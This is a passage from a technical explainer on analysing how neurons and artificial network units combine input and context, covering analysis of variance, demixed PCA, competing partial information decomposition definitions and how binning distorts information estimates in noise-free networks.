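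A reversal is stronger evidence. Rectification never reverses the order of two values, so if the noise is similar in every cell, a reversal in a unit's activations must already be present in its weighted sums, and the combination of input and context began further upstream. An interaction without a reversal may also begin upstream. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that two additive effects on an unmeasured intermediate variable produce an interaction in the outcome if that variable affects the outcome nonlinearly. In a deep network, the intermediate variable could be a unit several layers earlier.

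### Unequal cell counts

The variance parts add up to the total variance only when the data are balanced. For example, they don't for an additive unit with cell means 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the earlier unbalanced sample, where input and context agree 90% of the time.

The between-cell variance of these samples is 0.9. The average activation is 0.1 for one input and 1.9 for the other, so the input seems to account for a variance of 0.81, and so does the context. Together they seem to explain 180% of the between-cell variance, and subtracting this from 100% would give an interaction of $-80\%$.

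That error is obvious, but the error is harder to notice if input and context instead disagree 90% of the time. The between-cell variance is then 0.1 and each main effect is 0.01. Subtracting both main effects leaves 0.08, which is a possible value but attributes 80% of the between-cell variance to an interaction in a unit that has none.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a related failure with two simulated variables. The variables were uncorrelated when every cell had ten samples, but their correlation was 0.8 when two of the cells had 100. The paper's remedy is to calculate the decomposition from the cell means, so that each cell has equal weight regardless of its sample count. In both examples above, this gives the correct answer of 50% input, 50% context and no interaction. Means from cells with few samples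 are still noisy, and weighting cannot fill in the missing mean of an empty cell.

The analyst can fit an additive model to all the samples, then add the interaction and test whether the fit improves significantly. This is equivalent to the F test above when the cells have equal numbers of samples, and it remains correct when they don't.

### From one unit to a population

The same decomposition has a geometric meaning for a population if each unit's activation is one axis of a space and the average activity in each cell is a point. Bi and Zhou (2020), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained recurrent networks to respond at a particular location after a particular delay. To study how the networks represented location and elapsed time together, they calculated the variance due to each variable alone, pooled over all units, and subtracted both from the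 total. They call the remainder the mixed variance. It contains only the interaction because they analysed the networks with the noise turned off.

For two inputs and two contexts, the mixed variance is zero if

$$\mathbf r(x_1,c_1) - \mathbf r(x_1,c_2) = \mathbf r(x_2,c_1) - \mathbf r(x_2,c_2),$$

where $\mathbf r$ is the point for a cell. A change of context then moves both inputs by the same distance in the same direction, and the four points form a parallelogram. With more values, they form a grid in which every row is a shifted copy of every other row. Bi and Zhou prove that such a grid is sufficient for zero mixed variance and use simulations to check whether it is necessary. It is, at least when all cells have equal weight, because the mixed variance is then an average of squared interactions and can be zero only if every interaction is zero. At the opposite extreme, where all the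 variance is mixed, the rows have the same centre and tangle together. A population of exclusive-or units is one example.

The geometry helps predict whether a decoder trained in one context will work in another. Bi and Zhou tested how well a decoder could decode elapsed time at a new location after the activity there was shifted so that its centre matched that of the training data. The errors increased with the share of mixed variance. Without the shift, the decoder also made larger errors when the directions for time and location were far from perpendicular.

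Mixed variance is a single number for a whole population, so it doesn't distinguish a few strongly conjunctive units from a slight interaction in all of them. A readout may still be able to use an interaction that accounts for a small share of the variance. The interaction has to be large compared with the noise, and large main effects can make its share small without changing its size relative to the noise.

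Demixed principal component analysis goes further and finds the patterns of activity that carry the interaction. Ordinary principal component analysis looks for the weighted sums of units that capture the most variance, regardless of what causes it. In the version by Kobak and colleagues, the analyst first applies the ANOVA split to every unit. This gives one matrix of activity for each part, such as $X_\phi$ for the interaction. For each part, the method then finds two sets of weights by minimising

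$$\lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2 ,$$

where $X$ is the full activity. The decoder $D_\phi$ compresses the activity of all units into a few components, and the encoder $F_\phi$ uses them to reconstruct only the part of interest. A component does badly if it misses some of the interaction, but also if it lets in main effects or noise. The solution takes a linear regression followed by a principal component analysis of the regression's predictions. In practice, the method also needs a penalty on large weights, chosen by cross-validation, to avoid fitting noise.

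The method separated stimulus components from decision components in the activity of 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys comparing two vibrations, although many single neurons encoded both the stimulus and the decision. The components captured almost as much variance as ordinary principal components did. A later study, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, applied the method to activity from three tasks, with task and target location as the two variables.

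An interaction component can represent a single variable that is missing from the trial labels. In one dataset that Kobak and colleagues analysed, monkeys saw a square at one location and then a second square at either the same location or the opposite one. They labelled trials by the first square's location and by whether the two locations matched, and found strong interaction components. These components represented the second square's location, which the two labels together determine. In a smell task with rats, the interaction between odour and choice separated rewarded from unrewarded trials. As with the exclusive-or unit in the macaque task, choosing different labels would turn the interaction into a main effect.

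The method needs data for every combination of values, so Kobak and colleagues had to leave out the easiest odours in another rat experiment because the animals made almost no mistakes with them. In their datasets, it took about 100 neurons to separate the components satisfactorily, and separation is impossible if two variables affect the population along the same directions. A single unit can have a clear interaction in the F test, but its activity has only one dimension, so the method can't separate it into components.

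### What the means leave out

Testing the means is enough when the question is about average activation. A linear readout calculates a weighted sum, so its average score in each cell depends only on the cell means of the units it reads. If none of those units has an interaction in its means, the average score has none either. The means also contain all the information about an artificial unit's responses when it always gives the same activation for the same input and context. The F test is undefined in that case because activation doesn't vary within cells, but it is also unnecessary, since any interaction in the table is real and only its size is left to assess.

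In other cases, the input and context can affect the activation without changing its mean. Suppose a neuron always fires 5 spikes for the two rewarded combinations in the macaque task, square after blue and diamond after green. For the other two, it fires 2 spikes on half the trials and 8 on the rest. All four means are 5, so both main effects and the interaction are zero. Yet the spike count is enough to tell whether a trial is rewarded, which is one bit of information about the combination of colour and shape.

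The analyst can detect this effect by running the same decomposition on each sample's absolute distance from its cell mean. The average distances are 0, 3, 3 and 0, and all of their variance lies in the interaction. Differences in shape are harder to anticipate. A unit that produces 10 on one sample in a hundred and 0 otherwise has the same mean as a unit that always produces 0.1, and two distributions can share both mean and variance even though one is lopsided and the other symmetrical. To test the mean, then the spread, then the lopsidedness, the analyst would have to guess in advance which feature matters. Mutual information avoids this guess because it depends on the whole distribution of activations in each cell. It also does not change under any strictly increasing transformation of the activation.

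## Splitting the unit's information into input, context, shared and synergistic parts

An analyst can measure the mutual information between a unit's activation and the input, the context, or the two together. Suppose shape and colour are independent and equally common, and the gating unit from the macaque example always fires exactly 8 or 2 spikes. Shape and colour each provide 0.31 bits about the activation alone, and the pair provides 0.81. That is 0.19 bits more than the sum of the separate amounts, and these extra bits must come from the combination. The combination may well provide more than that. If shape and colour provide some of the same information about the activation, the sum of 0.62 counts that overlap twice, so the combination provides 0.19 bits plus the overlap.

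*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID) to measure shared and synergistic information separately. Earlier measures combined the two into a single number, whose sign depends on which is larger.

### The activation as target

A PID splits the information that two variables, the sources, give about a third, the target. Here the target is the unit's activation $Y$, and the sources are the input label $X$ and the context label $C$. Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015) used this arrangement in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* for a model neuron with one driving and one contextual input.

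Much neuroscience research reverses the roles, with the stimulus as the target and two recorded neurons as the sources. Synergy then means that the two neurons together provide information about the stimulus that neither provides alone. Suppose one neuron encodes only the shape, another encodes only the colour, and the target is whether the trial is rewarded. The pair has one bit of synergy about the reward, even though both neurons have pure selectivity. Synergy between neurons is therefore not evidence that either one is conjunctive.

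The numbers also change if the same three variables swap roles. With the gating unit's activation as the target, the BROJA definition below gives 0.31 bits of shared information and 0.50 bits of synergy. With shape as the target and activation and colour as the sources, the synergy is 0.19 bits and there is no shared information, because colour alone gives no information about shape. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, checked 19 definitions and found none in which the shared part always stays the same when the target and a source swap places.

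### Three equations for four unknowns

Let $U_X$ and $U_C$ be the information unique to the input and to the context, $\mathrm{Sh}$ the shared information and $\mathrm{Syn}$ the synergy. The parts have to agree with the mutual information:

$$I(Y;X) = U_X + \mathrm{Sh},$$
$$I(Y;C) = U_C + \mathrm{Sh},$$
$$I(Y;X,C) = U_X + U_C + \mathrm{Sh} + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

The data determine the left-hand sides, but three equations cannot fix four unknowns. For the gating unit, if the shared part is zero, 0.31 bits are unique to each source and 0.19 bits are synergistic. If the shared part is 0.31 bits, nothing is unique and 0.50 bits are synergistic. Any value in between also satisfies the equations, so the analyst also has to define one of the parts, usually the shared or the unique one. Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that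 some of the properties researchers want from such a definition are incompatible, and that no proposal is preferable for every purpose.

Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. Combining the equations gives

$$\mathrm{Syn} - \mathrm{Sh} = I(Y;X,C) - I(Y;X) - I(Y;C),$$
$$U_X - U_C = I(Y;X) - I(Y;C).$$

In *A comparison of partial information decompositions*, Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022) used the second difference to judge which of a neuron's two inputs was mainly driving it, because that difference is the same under every definition.

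The first difference also equals $I(X;C \mid Y) - I(X;C)$, where $I(X;C \mid Y)$ is the information that input and context give about each other once the activation is known. When the cells are balanced, $I(X;C)$ is zero and the other term cannot be negative, so synergy is at least as large as shared information. The gating unit shows how synergy can be larger. Shape alone does not help predict colour, but if the unit fired only 2 spikes to a square, the colour must have been green.

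Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, work out how much the four parts can vary if none may be negative. In balanced data, the shared part can lie anywhere from zero to the smaller of $I(Y;X)$ and $I(Y;C)$. Raising it by 0.1 bits takes 0.1 bits from each unique part and adds 0.1 bits to the synergy. The range is a single value when one source gives no information alone, as in the exclusive-or unit, or when it adds nothing to what the other gives, as in a unit that copies the context. An analyst can report this range before choosing a definition.

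### BROJA

The most established choice is BROJA, named after Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports that its use has grown steadily. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh et al., 2013) starts from a decision problem. Suppose Alice sees only the input and Bob sees only the context. Each chooses an action, and the payoff depends on the action and on the unit's activation. The input has unique information if Alice does better on average than Bob for some set of actions and payoffs.

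Alice's best result depends only on how the input relates to the activation, and Bob's only on how the context does. How input and context occur together makes no difference to either of them. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require unique information to depend only on the two pairings, $(Y,X)$ and $(Y,C)$. Let $\Delta_P$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ with the same two pairings as the real data. The unique information is

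$$U_X = \min_{Q \in \Delta_P} I_Q(Y;X \mid C),$$

the least that the input could add to the context in any of these distributions. The three equations then give the other parts.

For the gating unit, the minimum can be found by hand. The unit fires 8 spikes only for a square after blue. Among the trials with 2 spikes, a third have a square and a third have blue. In the real data these are different trials, but a distribution in $\Delta_P$ may put them together:

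| Probability under $Q$ | Square after blue | Diamond after green | Other two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 spikes | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 spikes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In this distribution, shape and colour always go together, so the shape adds nothing once the colour is known. Hence $U_X = 0$, and by symmetry $U_C = 0$. The 0.31 bits that each source gives are therefore all shared, which leaves $0.81 - 0.31 = 0.50$ bits of synergy.

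If a unit instead has a distinct activation in each of the four cells, its activation identifies both the input and the context. The two pairings then allow only one joint distribution, so the real distribution is the only member of $\Delta_P$. The input adds a full bit to what the context tells us about the activation, and all of that bit is unique to the input.

The next table gives the BROJA parts, in bits, for noise-free units whose input and context are independent fair bits. The activations are for the input–context combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. The last column shows the interaction's share of the between-cell variance, from the analysis of variance described earlier.

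| Unit | Activations | Unique to input | Unique to context | Shared | Synergy | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| AND (gating) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Sum | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Four levels, additive | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Four levels, interacting | 0, 10, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 99% |

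The sum unit's activation has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and input and context each provide 0.5 bits about it on their own. Both relate to the activation in the same way, so neither has unique information. The 0.5 bits are therefore shared, and the remaining 1.0 bit is synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues list the same values for a relabelled version of this unit. They also prove that the four-level unit has zero synergy. Their table of examples lists 1 bit for it, which must be a slip, because the parts would then add up to 3 bits when the activation has only 2.

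In the gating example, shape and colour were independent in the data, but the distribution that achieves BROJA's minimum makes them perfectly correlated. Liardi and colleagues report that critics consider BROJA's shared part too large because of this kind of added correlation, and that some also find the decision problem behind the definition too restrictive.

BROJA is also limited to two sources. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved that it cannot be extended to more sources within Williams and Beer's scheme while keeping every part non-negative. An analyst with two context variables, such as language and topic, can still treat each combination of their values as one context value.

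### What other definitions change

Williams and Beer's original definition, $I_{\min}$, works through the activations one at a time. The information that the input gives about a particular activation $y$ is

$$I(y;X) = \sum_x p(x \mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The analyst calculates this for the input and for the context, keeps the smaller value, and averages over all activations. Minimum mutual information (MMI) sets the shared part to the smaller of $I(Y;X)$ and $I(Y;C)$, without comparing the sources at each activation. Both definitions keep every part non-negative for any number of sources, and MMI is easy to calculate.

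Both definitions compare amounts of information without checking whether the content is the same. Suppose the input gives one bit about a four-level unit and the context gives another, independent bit. Both definitions count one bit as shared and add one bit of synergy, even though the two sources have no information in common. MMI also never assigns unique information to the weaker source, so it cannot identify a unit that carries separate information about input and context. MMI agrees with BROJA when the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number, but the labels in a crossed design are categorical.

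The four-level example can also be read as containing shared information, however, even though the input and context are independent. Liardi and colleagues point out that the unit's four activations could just as well be named A, B, C and D, with nothing to mark one bit as the input's and the other as the context's. Suppose the activation is A. The input rules out C and D, and the context rules out B and D, so both rule out D.

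$I_{\text{dep}}$ starts from a model in which input, context and activation are independent, and adds the dependencies between pairs of them one at a time, in every possible order. At each stage the model is the most random distribution consistent with the dependencies added so far. Adding the dependency between input and activation raises the joint information by an amount that depends on which dependencies are already in the model. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) describes the unique information of the input as the smallest of these increases.

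For the gating unit, the increases are 0.31, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.50 bits, so the unique part is 0.23 bits, the shared part 0.08 and the synergy 0.27. Like BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$ keeps all four parts non-negative and gives the four-level unit no shared information. But it loses the connection to decisions, because it assigns unique information to both sources even though Alice and Bob would do equally well in every decision about the gating unit.

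### Negative parts

The remaining definitions are pointwise, which means they split the information separately for each combination of input, context and activation before averaging. The information that input $x$ gives about activation $y$ on a single trial is $\log_2[p(y \mid x)/p(y)]$. It is negative, or misleading, if the input made the actual activation less likely. For example, the gating unit fires 2 spikes on three-quarters of all trials but on only half of the trials with a square. When a square comes after green and the unit fires 2 spikes, the square gives $-0.58$ bits of information about the activation.

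Such values always average to a non-negative mutual information, but their unique, shared and synergistic parts can have negative averages. Kay and colleagues call a negative unique part misinformation, meaning that this part of the source's information makes the correct activation harder to predict on average.

$I_{\text{ccs}}$ counts the overlap between the two sources' information on a given trial only if the single-trial values have the same sign. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) explains that the measure otherwise sets the shared part to zero. For the four-level unit, $I_{\text{ccs}}$ gives zero shared information, but a tiny change in the probabilities can abruptly change the sizes of its parts.

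The same article's own measure, $I_{\text{pm}}$, splits each single-trial value into an informative part, $-\log_2 p(x)$, and a misinformative part, $-\log_2 p(x \mid y)$. It takes the smaller of the two sources' values for each part, then subtracts the misinformative minimum from the informative one to get the shared information. In the gating unit, the input's unique information is $-1$ bit when a square comes after green and zero otherwise. A square comes after green in a quarter of the trials, so the average is $-0.25$ bits. The context has the same average unique information, and the synergy rises to 0.75 bits to compensate.

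*Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) defines the shared part, $I_{\text{sx}}$, as the information about the activation gained from the statement "the input is $x$ or the context is $c$", where $x$ and $c$ are the true values. In the four-level unit, the statement rules out one of four equally likely activations, which gives $\log_2(4/3) = 0.42$ bits. In the exclusive-or unit, it leaves three combinations of input and context, only one of which produces the actual activation. The probability of that activation therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the shared part is $-0.58$ bits. For the equations to hold, each source must then have 0.58 bits of unique information, even though neither source alone gives any information about the activation.

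The parts defined by $I_{\text{sx}}$ change smoothly with the probabilities, so researchers can train a network to increase or decrease a chosen part. Both $I_{\text{pm}}$ and $I_{\text{sx}}$ obey a chain rule, which lets researchers calculate the shared information about two targets one target at a time. Liardi and colleagues prove that no definition can satisfy both this rule and Williams and Beer's basic requirements, one of which is that adding a source never increases the shared part.

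The table lists the synergy of the same units, in bits, under several definitions. The first column of values gives the lowest possible synergy if no part is allowed to be negative.

| Unit | Lowest possible | $I_{\text{dep}}$ | BROJA | $I_{\min}$ and MMI | $I_{\text{pm}}$ | $I_{\text{sx}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| AND (gating) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
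| Sum | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Four levels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Van Santen and colleagues prove that MMI always gives at least as much synergy as BROJA, and BROJA at least as much as $I_{\text{dep}}$. BROJA is at the top of the non-negative range for the gating and sum units and at the bottom for the four-level unit. It satisfies 16 of the properties that Liardi and colleagues tabulate, more than any other definition, but the properties differ in importance, so the count is a weak reason to prefer it. For a unit with labelled input and context, BROJA is a reasonable default, mainly because its unique parts have a clear meaning. A synergy of 0.50 bits should still be reported with the name of the definition, and preferably with the possible range.

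### Synergy without interaction, and interaction without synergy

The sum unit is additive, so its interaction is zero, but BROJA gives it as much synergy as the exclusive-or unit. Every other non-negative definition also gives it at least 0.50 bits of synergy.

Addition alone is enough to produce the synergy, because one source gives more information about the activation when the other is known. If the input is unknown, the context gives only half a bit about the activation, since an activation of 1 can occur with either context. Once the input is known to be 0, the activation equals the context, so the context gives a full bit.

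The last unit in the BROJA table shows the opposite case. Its activations of 0, 10, 9 and 1 are nearly those of an exclusive-or unit, and 99% of the between-cell variance comes from the interaction. But its BROJA synergy is zero because the four values are all different. If the 9 were a 10 and the 1 were a 0, the unit would have one bit of synergy.

Choosing another definition would not help, because a PID uses only the probabilities of the activations and ignores their numerical values. All 19 definitions that Liardi and colleagues examined give the same parts when the analyst renames the activations one for one. Renaming 0, 10, 9 and 1 as 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns the interacting four-level unit into the additive one, so each of these definitions gives both units the same parts. Under MMI, both units have one bit of synergy.

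In a noise-free unit, even a small change in the activations can change the synergy abruptly. If the context adds 1.1 to the sum unit instead of 1, the activations become 0, 1.1, 1 and 2.1. The unit is still additive, but its activations are now all different, and the BROJA synergy drops from one bit to zero. Rauh and colleagues had noted more generally that distinguishing more values of the target can reduce both the shared part and the synergy. Noise would make 1 and 1.1 hard to distinguish in a recorded neuron, and wide enough bins would merge them in an artificial unit.

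Noise can also produce synergy without an interaction in the means. The neuron described earlier whose spike count varies only on unrewarded trials has one bit of synergy, even though its mean count is the same in all four conditions.

The presence or absence of synergy alone therefore doesn't establish whether a unit is conjunctive. The interaction test addresses that question directly, while the PID measures how much of the activation can be predicted from the input alone, from the context alone, from either one, or only from both together. Making claims about both conjunctive encoding and prediction requires both calculations.

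### Two sources of shared information

Input and context may share information about the activation only because they are correlated, as they do for the context-copying unit in the earlier unbalanced sample. Its PID has 0.53 shared bits, 0.47 bits unique to the context, and no synergistic or unique input information. Every non-negative PID definition gives these values, because the input adds no information about the activation once the context is known. After balancing, the full bit is unique to the context.

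The gating unit's input and context are independent, so its shared information comes from how the unit responds to them rather than from a correlation between them. The unit fires only 2 spikes whenever the input is a diamond or the context is green. On a trial with a diamond after green, either label alone is enough to predict the activation. Wibral and colleagues call this mechanistic shared information, and they call the kind that correlation produces source shared information. The distinction goes back to *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012).

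Kay and colleagues note that when the two inputs are independent, all the shared information must be mechanistic, which is a practical reason to balance the data before computing a PID. Unbalanced data may contain both source and mechanistic shared information, and many PID definitions provide no way to separate them.

Calling the remaining part mechanistic can still suggest more than the data support. Its size depends on the definition. For the gating unit, it is 0.31 bits under BROJA but only 0.08 under $I_{\text{dep}}$. Liardi and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities once the activations are renamed, as the two four-level units do. In such cases, a measure that uses only probabilities cannot identify the mechanism. Van Santen and colleagues likewise conclude that claiming two sources act jointly on the target requires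 assumptions from outside the data.

### Modulation compared with arithmetic

If a PID cannot identify a mechanism from data alone, it can still show what a known mechanism does. Kay and Phillips (2018), in *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions*, simulated a unit with a driving input $r$ and a contextual input $c$, in order to compare context that adjusts the response to the drive with context that enters through ordinary arithmetic. The unit's output was 1 or $-1$, and the probability of a 1 was

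$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-T(r,c)}}.$$

They tried eight versions of $T$. Four were arithmetic: $r+c$, $r-c$, $rc$ and $r/c$. The other four were modulatory:

$$M_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}r(1+e^{rc}), \qquad M_2 = r + rc,$$
$$M_3 = r(1+\tanh(rc)), \qquad M_4 = r\,2^{rc}.$$

In $M_1$, the context can strengthen or weaken the effect of the drive but never reverse it. With a drive of $r = 1$ and no context, the output is 1 with a probability of 73%. A context of 5 raises this to almost 100%, and a context of $-5$ lowers it only to 62%. If the drive is zero, $M_1$ is zero and the probability is 50% whatever the context.

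For each version, Kay and Phillips generated a million samples in each of four conditions: strong drive with almost no context, almost no drive with strong context, weak drive with almost no context, and weak drive with moderate context. In the first simulation, both inputs took positive and negative values, and their correlation was 0.8 or 0.2. They sorted each input into six bins and computed five PIDs: $I_{\min}$, BROJA, $I_{\text{dep}}$, $I_{\text{ccs}}$ and $I_{\text{proj}}$, an early alternative to $I_{\min}$.

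With almost no context, the modulatory functions behaved much like addition and subtraction. When the drive was almost absent and the context was strong, the modulatory functions transmitted practically no information, while addition and subtraction transmitted most of the information the context provided. An experimenter using weak context could therefore easily mistake a modulatory unit for an additive one.

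In this simulation, multiplication and division transmitted mainly synergy and no unique information. This is expected when inputs can be positive or negative, because the sign of a product is the exclusive-or of the signs of its factors. $M_1$ produced much less synergy, and only when the drive was weak. With strongly correlated inputs, moderate context increased the information about a weak drive by 0.4 bits compared with almost no context. Most of the increase was shared, and some was unique to the drive. $M_1$ is not additive, so this is another example of an interaction that doesn't produce much synergy.

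$M_2$ was closer to multiplication when the drive was weak and the context moderate, even though it looks like a mild modification of the drive. This is because $r + rc$ equals $r(1+c)$, which reverses the effect of the drive whenever the context is below $-1$. With $r = 1$ and $c = -5$, the probability of an output of 1 is only 2%.

Kay and Phillips had proposed that a modulatory unit should transmit unique information about the drive but not about the context. $I_{\min}$, BROJA and $I_{\text{proj}}$ gave nearly identical results, which supported this. $I_{\text{dep}}$ did not support it, because it gave $M_1$, $M_3$ and $M_4$ some information unique to the context when neither input was near zero. $I_{\text{ccs}}$ made some unique parts negative, by about 0.2 bits in one condition, and increased the shared and synergistic parts by the same amount. Van Santen and colleagues later showed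 that under every non-negative definition, the stronger source's unique information is at least the difference between the two sources' information, but whether the weaker source has any depends on the definition. The disagreement over unique context information fits this result. A finding that a unit has "no unique information about the context" can therefore result from choosing BROJA.

The inputs affect the decomposition as much as the definition does. Reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 turned much of the shared information into unique information for every function except multiplication and division. In the second simulation, almost all the inputs were positive, and Kay and Phillips shifted each $T$ so that the two outputs were equally common. Multiplication now transmitted mainly shared information instead of synergy when the inputs were strongly correlated and neither was close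 to zero. When both inputs are positive, increasing either one increases the product, so the exclusive-or pattern disappears.

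## Measuring information in continuous, noise-free activations

The units decomposed so far, like recorded neurons, had few possible activations, noisy outputs, or both. A hidden neuron in an ordinary artificial network instead has a real-valued activation that its input fully determines. The analyst therefore has to choose how precisely to measure the activation before calculating any information, and this choice can greatly affect the decomposition.

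### Infinite or constant information

Suppose a unit's input is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the unit outputs it unchanged. To one decimal place, its activation gives $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the input, and to three decimal places it gives about 10 bits. Each further decimal place adds another 3.3 bits, and without noise there is no last decimal place, so the mutual information is infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) shows that this is a problem for training as well as for analysis. A training objective built from such quantities is either infinite for almost every setting of the weights or constant over regions of them, which leaves no gradient to follow.

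If the inputs are a finite set of examples, the information is finite but usually uninteresting. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains that a strictly increasing nonlinear function gives every example its own activation for practically any choice of weights. The activation therefore identifies the example, and with 4,096 equally likely examples the information is 12 bits before, during and after training, whatever the unit computes. A rectified unit loses some information because it outputs zero for every negative weighted sum. If half the sums are negative and the other activations are all different, the information is 6.5 bits, but even this figure depends only on how many sums are negative.

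### The information-plane dispute

Some well-known results in deep-learning theory turned out to depend on this problem. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a small network to sort 4,096 twelve-bit patterns into two classes. Its hidden units used tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to 1. The researchers divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and calculated how much information each layer's binned activations carried about the input pattern and about the correct class. They plotted these two quantities against each other on what they called the information plane. Both quantities rose early in training, and then the information about the input slowly fell. They interpreted the fall as compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail, and proposed that it explains why networks perform well on new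 examples.

The true information about the input stayed at 12 bits throughout. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the fall to the binning, using a single tanh unit with a normally distributed input. When the incoming weight is small, the activations stay near zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When the weight is very large, almost every activation is close to $-1$ or 1, so nearly all of them land in two bins and the binned information falls to about 1 bit.

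When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh units with rectified units, which have no upper limit to saturate at, the hidden layers no longer showed compression. Compression also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network when they spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum instead of the activation. At full machine precision, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits.

Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates do track how tightly the activations for different examples cluster. In their simplest demonstration, a tanh unit receives the inputs $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3 and learns to separate 3 from the others. They add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output, which makes the information finite. Training first spreads the four activations apart, so the information rises. It then pushes three of them towards the same end of the tanh function,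 and the information falls as they merge. Making the noise much larger, with nothing else changed, removes this "compression", because those three activations are then indistinguishable from the start and the information only rises.

Later studies have not settled how common compression is:

- Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, fitted their bins to each layer at each stage of training. They found compression in some rectified networks and not in others that differed only in their random starting weights.
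- *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase after fitting in a classifier of handwritten digits.
- Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1, so that the information is finite. Compression was frequent, but it accompanied better accuracy in some combinations of task and architecture and worse accuracy in others.

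Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, argues that results from different estimators are not directly comparable, because plots with the same axis labels show different things. The same caution applies to decompositions of single units.

### Labels in place of whole inputs

With crossed data, an analyst can ask the easier question of how much information an activation gives about labels such as "square" or "after blue", which many different examples can share. This information can't exceed the entropy of the labels, which is 2 bits for two inputs and two contexts in balanced data.

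Variation among examples with the same labels takes the place of noise. Suppose the activations for two equally common labels are normally distributed around 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distributions overlap, so an activation of 0.6 could come from either, and the activation carries about 0.49 bits of information about the label, however precisely the analyst reads it. Unlike the noise in a neuron, this variation depends on the choice of examples, so less varied examples can make the same unit look more informative.

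Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, note that information about class labels also degenerates when every example has its own activation. At full precision, each activation in a finite sample occurs once, so it identifies an example and therefore its labels. In balanced two-by-two data, a unit unrelated to either label will appear to give the full 2 bits. To avoid this, the analyst has to group or smooth the activations enough for examples to overlap.

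Grouping activations into bins cannot make up for having only one example per input-context cell. With ten inputs, ten contexts and a different activation in each of the 100 cells, the activation appears to give 6.6 bits about the labels. The BROJA decomposition splits this into 3.3 bits unique to the input and 3.3 bits unique to the context, with no shared or synergistic information. Filling the cells with random numbers would give the same result. Coarser bins would change these figures but would not add any variation within cells.

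### One unit, three decompositions

The sum unit lost all its BROJA synergy when the context added 1.1 instead of 1. Bins can restore the synergy, depending on where their edges fall. Consider a similar unit,

$$Y = X + 1.01C,$$

where $X$ and $C$ are independent fair bits and the four activations are 0, 1, 1.01 and 2.01. If the analyst divides the range from 0 to 2.01 into equal bins, the BROJA parts in bits are:

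| Number of bins | Activations that share a bin | Unique to input | Unique to context | Shared | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 with 1; 1.01 with 2.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 with 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 with 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With two bins, the unit appears to copy the context. With three, it has the same decomposition as the original sum unit. The synergy disappears with four bins and returns with five.

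Even with many bins, the estimated synergy can depend on whether their number is odd or even. Any even number of bins puts an edge at 1.005, between the two middle activations, while any odd number up to 199 puts both in the central bin. An analyst who tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 bins would find no synergy each time and might conclude that the result was robust, but 11, 21, 51 and 101 bins would each give one bit. Moving the bin edges while keeping the width fixed reveals this kind of instability.

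### What the remedies assume

Rectified units that are mostly inactive are a useful test because they are common and most of their activations are exactly zero. Suppose a unit always outputs zero in three of four equally common cells. In the fourth, it outputs zero on 60% of examples and a value between 0.05 and 0.4 on the rest. Knowing whether the unit is active gives 0.23 bits about the labels, and knowing its exact positive value adds nothing.

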